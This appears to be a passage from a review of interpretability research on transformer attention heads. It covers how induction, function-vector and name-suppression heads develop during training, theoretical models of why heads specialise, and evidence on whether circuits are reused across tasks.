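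| Measure | Heads spared | Effect of ablating induction heads | Effect of ablating FV heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ten examples | none | larger than for random heads | larger still |
| Accuracy with ten examples | top 2% on the other score | close to that of random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | still large |
| Loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500 | top 2% on the other score | the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters | the smaller effect |

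Much of the apparent importance of induction heads for learning from examples therefore came from heads that score high on both measures. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, but the gap in importance grew with model size. The reason is unclear, because FV scores show no clear trend with size.

Induction heads mattered more on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, although the gap shrank in larger models. Both claims can be right because they concern different abilities. In the smallest models, however, ablating either kind of head changed the loss measure no more than ablating random heads did, which is hard to reconcile with the clear effect that Olsson and colleagues found in small models.

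The comparison also favours FV heads somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect in prompts with examples, but selected induction heads only by where they attend in random text. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because the test prompts have the same general form as those used to select the FV heads.

### From induction heads to FV heads

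Yin and Steinhardt then scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared near step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, long before the function vector (FV) heads did. FV heads can't explain that early improvement, so induction heads may matter more for learning from examples early in training than in the finished model. Ablating the induction heads at early checkpoints would test this.

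Many heads that ended training as strong FV heads were induction heads earlier. Their induction scores were once as high as those of the specialised induction heads, but fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the other direction, since the heads that ended as induction heads had low FV scores throughout. This is partly because induction develops first, so a head had little opportunity to be an FV head before becoming an induction head.

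The paper offers two conjectures to explain the pattern. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, induction gives the model a simple way to use its context, and some heads later replace it with a mechanism that works better. The changes in individual heads during training support this, as does the small effect of ablating the remaining induction heads in large models. FV heads also tend to be in slightly deeper layers, which might mean they compute something more abstract. But some FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint, so a head doesn't have to go through an induction stage to become an FV head.

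The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because they divide their attention among several functions while still doing induction. This would explain why the two scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt mainly object that ablating FV heads outside the top 2% for induction still seriously harms performance, although these heads should matter less if the combination were essential.

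That objection is weaker than it looks. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, while a head at the 95th percentile ranks about 50th. A typical FV head can therefore count as "non-induction" in this test and still do a fair amount of induction. Gemma 2 2B provides better evidence against the second conjecture. Bakalova and colleagues found that the attention that gathers the task signal in this model hardly depends on the query word, whereas an induction head's attention does.

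None of this shows that FV heads need induction heads to develop. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still form, which would test the first conjecture much more directly.

### Copying before suppression

The name task is a clearer case of one function developing before another. Dahiya and Blondin followed it through training in Pythia models and found a period when the models did worse than chance. At step 2,000, the 160M model gave the right name the higher logit in only 31.7% of sentences. In the sentence about Mary and John, it tended to give "John" the higher logit. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling during this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the problem was not visible in the overall loss.

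The low point also appeared in nine other 160M models trained with different random seeds, data orders or initial weights. All nine fell below chance, to an average of 27.7%. With new names and sentence templates, the original model scored 34.2%.

At the low point, the model's computation at the second "John" hurts its performance. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream there with random noise of the same size, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.17, so the model now slightly preferred "Mary". The same replacement ruins the finished model's performance, so the information at this position goes from harmful early in training to essential later.

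The researchers looked for the heads that promote "John" at the low point by searching for heads whose removal improves the logit difference, then tested them on new names and templates. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with averages over sentences in which no name repeats. An output from a single sentence would have brought in that sentence's names, which could have changed the result. The replacement improved the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. In the 160M model, 200 sets of other heads, chosen to have similar attention and output, had almost no effect when replaced.

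This shows that the heads are harmful, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the values that these heads read at the first "John" with values from a sentence that had a different name there. The heads' output moved away from "John" and towards the new name, as expected if they copy names. Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the model detects the repetition and gives a repeated name an extra boost, but two mentions raised a name's logit by less than the sum of what each added alone.

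The head that later does most to correct the error barely functions at this stage. In the 160M model it is head 8.9, which the researchers identified at the end of training and then traced backward:

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
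| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

A head can become active at the same time as the model recovers without causing the recovery. To test for a causal role, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's query, key, value and output weights from the finished model into the model at its low point, and left everything else unchanged. They measured the result as a share of the eventual improvement in the logit difference:

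`share recovered = (with transplant − low point) / (end of training − low point)`

For the 160M model this is (0.85 + 0.75) / (3.79 + 0.75), or about 35%.

| Model | Logit difference at low point | With the transplanted head | At end of training | Share recovered | Share recovered with eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
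| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The last column is a control that transplants eight random heads instead of the one suppressing head, to test whether any weights from the finished model would help. The researchers left out the 20 heads that do most to promote the right name, so the control does not show that only the suppressing head's weights would help. Adding eight such heads to the transplant in the 410M model raised the share recovered from 67.9% to 88.1%.

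In another control, Dahiya and Blondin inserted the finished head's output instead of its weights, and compared the effect with that of inserting the output of one other head of about the same size. In the 160M model, the suppressing head's output raised the logit difference by 0.58 and the other head's raised it by 0.01. In the 410M model, the suppressing head's output raised it by 0.75 and the other head's lowered it by 0.35.

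The early head must learn to attend and write differently before it can suppress the repeated name, because strengthening its existing output helps little. When the researchers multiplied that output by up to 16 in the 160M model, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%.

The transplanted head worked with the early model's own activations, so much of the information it needs must already be present at the low point. Suppression is therefore unlikely to develop late only because the model can't yet detect the repetition. It may instead have little use until the model copies names, or the order may come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin point out that telling these explanations apart would require changing the data or intervening during training.

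Two GPT-2 models from independent training runs showed the same order, with repetition misleading the model before the suppressing head had much effect. At step 1,500, when repetition already misled the model, removing the head that later became the suppressing head changed the logit difference by only about −0.002. The suppressing head differed between the runs, so the order seems more consistent than which head does the suppressing.

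### The same function in different heads

Even within one training run, a function can move from some heads to others. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) searched for induction heads at eight to ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right token at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position.

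All three models had such heads early in training, and most of the heads that made up the final set appeared within the first 2%. But the early set also contained heads that later dropped out. Xu compared the set at the first checkpoint that had any induction heads with the set at the end:

`overlap = heads in both sets / heads in either set`

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, heads joined the set but none left. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the pattern, falling from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times. The sets have only three or four heads at the end, so a single head can change the overlap considerably. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu used other thresholds.

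A head that no longer attends like an induction head may still contribute to induction. Xu checked this by zeroing heads in the finished models and measuring accuracy on repeated random tokens:

| Heads removed | Earlier pattern | Final pattern | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in Pythia 1B | induction | attention sink | +0.3 |
| 10.2 in OLMoE | induction | attention sink | −0.3 |
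| 6.1 in OLMoE | induction | duplicate-token | −3.1 |
| 3.15 in OLMoE | duplicate-token | duplicate-token | −3.2 |

An attention sink is a head that gives most of its attention to the first token regardless of the text. Heads that became sinks had stopped contributing to induction. Head 6.1, which became a duplicate-token head, still contributed, probably through the second route to induction that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. That route starts by finding the earlier copy of the current token. Induction also depends on head 3.15, which never attended like an induction head.

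The finished models scored only about 4–5% on this test, so a loss of three points is proportionally large but easy to confuse with noise. Xu therefore compared each result with ablations of random heads in the same layers, and the effects of heads 6.1 and 3.15 stood out clearly. Heads moved from induction to duplicate detection in only one model, and each model comes from a single training run.

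These results bear on the conjectures about FV heads because some of the heads that look like sinks in random text could be FV heads, which Xu did not test for. A head that extracts a task from examples has none to use in a random sequence, so its attention to the first token there does not show that it has no function. A falling induction score also does not by itself show that a head has left the induction circuit.

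Attention sinks also complicate the idea that attention takes shape in a single phase change. In OLMo, several induction heads were present after 23 billion tokens of training, but the share of heads acting as sinks jumped later, from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. In the other two models, the share rose gradually. The jump in OLMo may also have been more gradual than it appears, because there were so few checkpoints.

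### Why identical heads diverge

All the heads in a layer have the same design and read the same residual stream, and at first they differ only in their random weights. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies why they learn different things, and why they do so in stages, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

Each input is a sequence of L random vectors with D dimensions. One of them, at a random position s, also contains a signal, and the task is to output that vector. In the simplest version the signal has two parts:

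`x_s = noise + a · u_1 ± b · u_2`

The directions u₁ and u₂ are the same in every sequence. The first part never changes, but the second is positive in half of the sequences and negative in the other half. Each head h has one trainable vector k_h, which determines where it attends, and the model averages the heads' outputs:

`output = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_j softmax over j ( k_h · x_j ) x_j`

With two heads, training has two stages. At first both heads learn u₁, because attending to vectors that contain u₁ helps in every sequence, and the heads remain nearly identical. Later, one head also learns +u₂ and the other −u₂, so each becomes better at finding one of the two kinds of signal.

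The delay comes from the changing sign. As long as no head is aligned with u₂, a small step towards it helps with half of the sequences and hurts equally with the rest, so the average gradient is zero. Moving both heads in the same direction doesn't help either. The loss falls only if the heads move apart, and the only thing that starts this is the small accidental difference between their initial weights. That difference then grows exponentially:

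`difference(t) ≈ difference(0) · e^(Ct)`

`time to specialise ≈ (1/C) · log( √D / η )`

Here η is the scale of the initial weights and C measures how strongly the loss favours separation. With D = 10,000 and η = 1, a head's initial alignment with u₂ is typically about 0.01 and has to grow about a hundredfold before it has much effect. In a simulation of this size, the heads began to learn u₁ after about one unit of training time and separated along u₂ after about ten.

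This shows how a change can look sudden even though the process behind it has been under way all along, because for most of that time the difference is too small to affect the loss. Sagitova and colleagues also conjecture, with support from simulations but no proof, that the transition becomes perfectly sharp as D grows.

If the signal has several variable parts of different strength, the heads separate along the strongest first and the weakest last. They learn parts of equal strength together. Standard heads learn mixtures of the parts, so with two variable parts, four heads learn the four combinations of plus and minus. Some heads start out moving to the wrong side and switch later, which makes the final division more even.

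In this model, standard softmax attention had higher error than versions that let a head switch off. Each head's softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head that responds to +u₂ still has to attend to something when the sequence contains −u₂, and this adds noise to the average. Real models may get part of the benefit of switching off from attention sinks, which add little to the head's output if the first token's value vector is small.

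### Training time and the amount of data

When every training step uses new text, a model that has trained for longer has also seen more data, so either the extra training or the extra data could allow its heads to specialise. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separate the two in *Attention Head Specialization* by fixing the size of the dataset.

The researchers first trained small BERT models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides, on datasets of different sizes. Some heads in such models learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads appeared sharply, and the learning curves changed abruptly, as the dataset grew through a certain range of sizes. The researchers used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, so the smaller datasets did not fail to produce these heads merely because training had stopped too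 early or gone on too long.

They then used the solvable model to calculate which weights minimise the training error on N sequences plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The result depends on the ratio α = N/D. The two heads are aligned only with u₁ until α passes a critical value, above which they separate along u₂ and the test error begins to fall faster. This is a phase transition in the strict physics sense, because the error has a kink at the critical value when N and D are infinitely large.

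With a weak penalty, there is an additional phase between these two in which the heads differ only because each has fitted random details of the training data, and neither has learned u₂. A difference between two heads' attention patterns is therefore not enough to show that they have specialised in anything useful.

When the signal has several variable parts, each has its own threshold. Stronger parts need less data, which gives the same order as in training time. Catteau and colleagues show that for the first part to be learned, the two thresholds are governed by the same constant:

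`time to specialise / log( √D / η ) → 1/C`

`critical α / λ → 1/C`

The constant C sets the rate at which the heads separate. A feature is learned sooner and from fewer examples if the loss falls steeply when heads begin to separate to learn it. Some of the stages seen in training may therefore reflect how much data a feature requires, and not only the path that training takes. The equality is exact only when the initial weights are very small and the penalty is very strong.

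The calculation for fixed datasets also relies on replica symmetry, an assumption from statistical physics that nobody has proved for this kind of problem. Simulations agree with its predictions in the cases the researchers tried. The BERT results resemble the theory, but a real model can only show a steep change, not an exact kink. The training runs also did not necessarily reach the lowest possible loss.

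Both theories describe a single layer with no MLP or residual stream, where the query is fixed and the heads' outputs are averaged. In one layer, an induction circuit can't form and no head can respond to a word that another head has predicted, so the theories don't explain why copying develops before suppression. They also assume that features are independent and equally available from the start. In a real transformer, a function may become worth learning only once another exists. For example, Exoo and colleagues' small model learned to look up variables only after it could add.

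## Whether the same heads serve different tasks

A head that copies names or suppresses repeated words could also be useful in tasks unlike the one where researchers found it. If so, researchers can learn something about the model in general by studying a circuit for name completion. But if every task has its own circuit, they would have to find the circuit for each task to explain the whole model.

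"Circuit reuse" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the same head matters in two tasks. A stronger one is that it performs the same operation in both, such as copying whatever it attends to. The strongest is that it also affects the same later heads through the same few directions in the residual stream. A head could matter in two tasks for unrelated reasons, or copy in both while different later heads use the result.

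### From names to coloured objects

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared name completion with a task about coloured objects. A prompt for the second task gives one solved example, lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

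Path patching revealed similar steps in the two tasks. Duplicate-token and induction heads link the second "pencil" to the first, as they link the two mentions of a repeated name. At the end of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads collect the object from the question and change the queries of the mover heads, which copy a colour. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. The duplicate signal helps the mover heads find the right word in this task, whereas in name completion it steers them away from the repeated name.

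The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, and 25 of them (78%) are in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover are only in the name circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the colour circuit. Many of the shared movers copy what they attend to in both tasks, which is good evidence that the tasks share an operation as well as heads.

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues examined a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only three of the 18 components in the circuit for this task are also in the name circuit, and four are in the colour circuit. But nine of the 18 are MLP blocks, which the other two circuits exclude by construction. The other nine are heads, and a third or more of them are shared with each of the other circuits, mostly because they perform induction.

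The inhibition heads were active on coloured objects but spread their attention over all the colours, which slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, the negative mover, or both to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
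| All four | 93.7% |

Forcing all four introduced no new errors. This repair, like the one for longer lists, requires knowing the right answer. The negative mover's result is also weak evidence of reuse, because any head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to would help if forced to attend to the wrong colours.

The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they changed what later heads did. The movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection between inhibition heads and movers therefore works on a second task when given the right input, although the unmodified model makes little use of it there. Merullo and colleagues suggest that information about the requested object may arrive too late, since the content gatherers are in nearly the same layers as the inhibition heads. They did not test whether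 the signal travels along the same directions in both tasks, as the low-rank channels later found in GPT-2 Small would allow.

### Consistency and specificity

Two circuits may also overlap because every task needs the same components. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

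For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP block and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. They then measured two properties:

`consistency = average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit`

`specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is ablated`

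To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an example's circuit has 70 components and 63 of them are also in the task's circuit. The example's consistency is then 90%. If ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 80 percentage points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 78 on average, the specificity gap is 2 points. A gap near zero means that a task depends about as much on other tasks' circuits as on its own.

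Li and Subramani estimated importance with two gradient-based approximations to activation patching, called EAP-IG and RelP. They also repeated the analysis on individual MLP neurons:

| Circuit made of | Method | Median consistency | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
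| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. Circuits of neurons are task-specific, but they vary greatly from one example to the next. Mean ablation gave similar results to zero ablation.

Li and Subramani suggest two explanations for the overlap. The method may be too coarse, since it analyzes whole heads and MLP blocks. Two tasks might use different features in the same MLP block, and the analysis would still count that block as shared. Or the tasks could really reuse the same components, because training produces general operations, such as retrieval and binding, that support many tasks. In that case, the shared components are worth studying in themselves.

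The test is less informative about attention heads than it appears from the table. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and ablating them all would probably ruin performance on any task. The specificity gap could therefore be close to zero even if each task used different heads.

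Of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 are MLP blocks and only three are attention heads, which supports this concern. Each task's circuit has roughly 30 to 45 heads, so most of the heads are not common to all six tasks, but that doesn't make them task-specific. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked, other tasks were usually damaged at least as much as the first. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average. Some of the unshared components may be noise from the attribution method.

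One of the three shared heads, 4.10, is an attention sink. Head 15.18 looks more like a reusable operation. From the end of the prompt, it gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in name completion. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the first token and the rest of the prompt and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These attention patterns come from 16 prompts per task and don't show what the heads write.

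Overlap also depends on how researchers look for circuits. On the measure Xu used for induction heads (components in both sets as a share of those in either), EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had only 0.23.

The objection about MLP blocks does not apply to the 78% overlap between names and colours, which counts only heads. Merullo and colleagues also examined what those heads do. But they did not test whether ablating either circuit damages unrelated tasks, so some of the shared heads could be necessary for tasks in general. The same could be true of the entrainment heads that recur across relations, because removing them also made the model worse at using information in the prompt.

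### The same head under a different instruction

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) kept the heads and the information in the prompt fixed and changed only the task. Each prompt stated which of three connections (A to B, B to C, and A to C) were present in a small graph. One instruction asked whether both steps of the path from A through B to C were present, and another asked about the direct connection from A to C.

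In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same nudge to an early head's output moved a later head more than twice as far along a chosen direction under the direct-connection instruction as under the path instruction (0.0238 against 0.0107). But it moved the residual stream in a later layer less under the direct-connection instruction (0.0346 against 0.0446). All the components in between stayed active, so these figures include indirect effects and don't isolate a channel between two heads.

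Mohapatra and Bassett gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B the instructions "read fact 1" and "read fact 2". They calculated the average difference between the activations under the two instructions and added it before layer 12, leaving the written instruction unchanged. Both models then answered the other question in all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random changes of the same size did not change any answers.

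The table shows how much the outputs of two later heads in each model changed when a fact went from absent to present. The values are mean squared changes, measured with the written instruction "read fact 1".

| Head | Fact 1, before edit | Fact 1, after edit | Fact 2, before edit | Fact 2, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 26.9 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 32.7 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
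| Qwen 24.17 | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen 32.13 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

Each head may perform the same operation in both tasks, carrying whichever fact the task requires, much as a name mover copies whichever name its query selects. It responds to different facts in the two tasks, but after the edit it responds to fact 2 about as strongly as it had responded to fact 1. This shift also occurred throughout the later layers. Restoring either head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither head controls the task on its own.

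Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether the relation between two heads changes with the task. They changed an earlier head's output by a vector a, recorded the resulting change b in a later head, and did this for two directions:

`map = ½ ( b₁a₁ᵀ / ‖a₁‖² + b₂a₂ᵀ / ‖a₂‖² )`

The map predicts how the later head will respond to a new change in the earlier one. They made one map with the edit and another without it. If the relation between the heads were the same in both tasks, the two maps would be identical, and the map for the current task would predict no better than their average. Using the current task's map reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen.

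The Gemma result is good evidence that a shared head can affect a later head differently depending on the task. The Qwen result is much weaker, perhaps because the relation is mostly stable or because a linear map describes it poorly in both conditions. In versions of both models fine-tuned on graph tasks, the same change to the earlier head produced a mean squared response 1.4 to 1.5 times as large when the fact in question could affect the answer as when it could not. The heads called cancellers in Pythia also change roles, opposing the right answer on some tasks and supporting it on another.

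### Attention in a production model

Most of this evidence comes from open models and short templates. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Researchers give each feature a label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle", based on the text that activates it.

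If the stream at the attending position is a sum of features f_m with strengths a_m, and the stream at the earlier position is a sum of features g_n with strengths b_n, the attention score splits into pairs:

`q_i · k_j ≈ Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (W_Q f_m) · (W_K g_n)`

Each term is how much one pair of features contributes to the score. To find out what a head's attention does, Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much of one feature's effect on a feature in the next layer passes through that head.

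The researchers applied the method to a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after another "Aunt", where the model correctly predicts "Sally". The heads that carry the name forward seem to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of about 3–10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, suppressing the feature in fewer than half as many heads was enough, so part of the reason so many heads were needed was that others compensated.

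A different prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary". The attention scores for this prompt combined two matches, one between "Mary" and the token after an earlier "Mary", and one between features for the names of aunts and uncles. A head can therefore use more than one kind of match in a single step.

These cases explain attention on particular prompts but don't show that the same heads perform the same operation in different tasks. Kamath and colleagues don't expect the role they observed for a head on one prompt to be its only role. The method also explains attention scores better than final attention weights, which depend on competition between positions.

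Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined individual heads in the same model across much more varied text. Earlier work had studied one head for its role in measuring line width, where it attends from one line break to the previous one. This head also links the parts of years that the tokenizer splits, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words. These three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. The head therefore matters in several tasks but does not perform the same operation in all of them, at least at the level of detail researchers can currently describe.

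However, a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions also helps classify sentiment and follow a dialogue between two speakers in other text. Its OV circuit copies information from the attended token in all these cases, while its QK circuit seems to direct attention to content that earlier layers have marked as relevant. The features involved differ between tasks, but the head's key weights map many of them to similar directions. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

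Luger and colleagues therefore suspect that the answer-selection head has one general function. But they examined only a few examples closely and couldn't define the function precisely enough to test it on all of them. This head is the best candidate for a shared operation in a production model, but the evidence isn't yet conclusive.

Even a precise result on a narrow test can miss much of what a head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in the same country when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But many of the texts on which this head was most active had no obvious odd one out, and some weren't about places.

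In one of those texts, about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at "a", and the later head's keys read them. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. This is a clear case of key composition, but one text doesn't show that the model reuses the connection across tasks.

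### Whether a head is the right unit

A whole head can be too large a unit for comparing tasks, because it may contain several separate operations. The line-width head is the clearest example. The query–key directions that Lee and colleagues found for binding, and others for semantic categories, are also only parts of a head. Two tasks could use different parts of the same head, and a count of shared heads would miss the difference.

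A head can also be too small a unit if several heads perform an operation together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues discuss attention superposition, the idea that attention features may be spread over several heads instead of each belonging to one. This can happen in a toy model, but they present their work on it as preliminary. The groups of heads involved in predicting "Sally" fit the idea, though they could also be redundant copies of the same mechanism.

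A better unit for claims about shared channels would be the signal that one head writes and another reads, such as the low-dimensional signals that Franco and Crovella look for or the rank-1 parts of inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small.

Smaller units don't necessarily explain a task better. In Li and Subramani's experiments, MLP neurons were specific to tasks, but few of them recurred across examples of the same task. Sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B had almost the same problem. Neither analysis divided attention heads into their query–key or output parts, so it remains open whether those parts would both recur across examples of a task and be specific to it.
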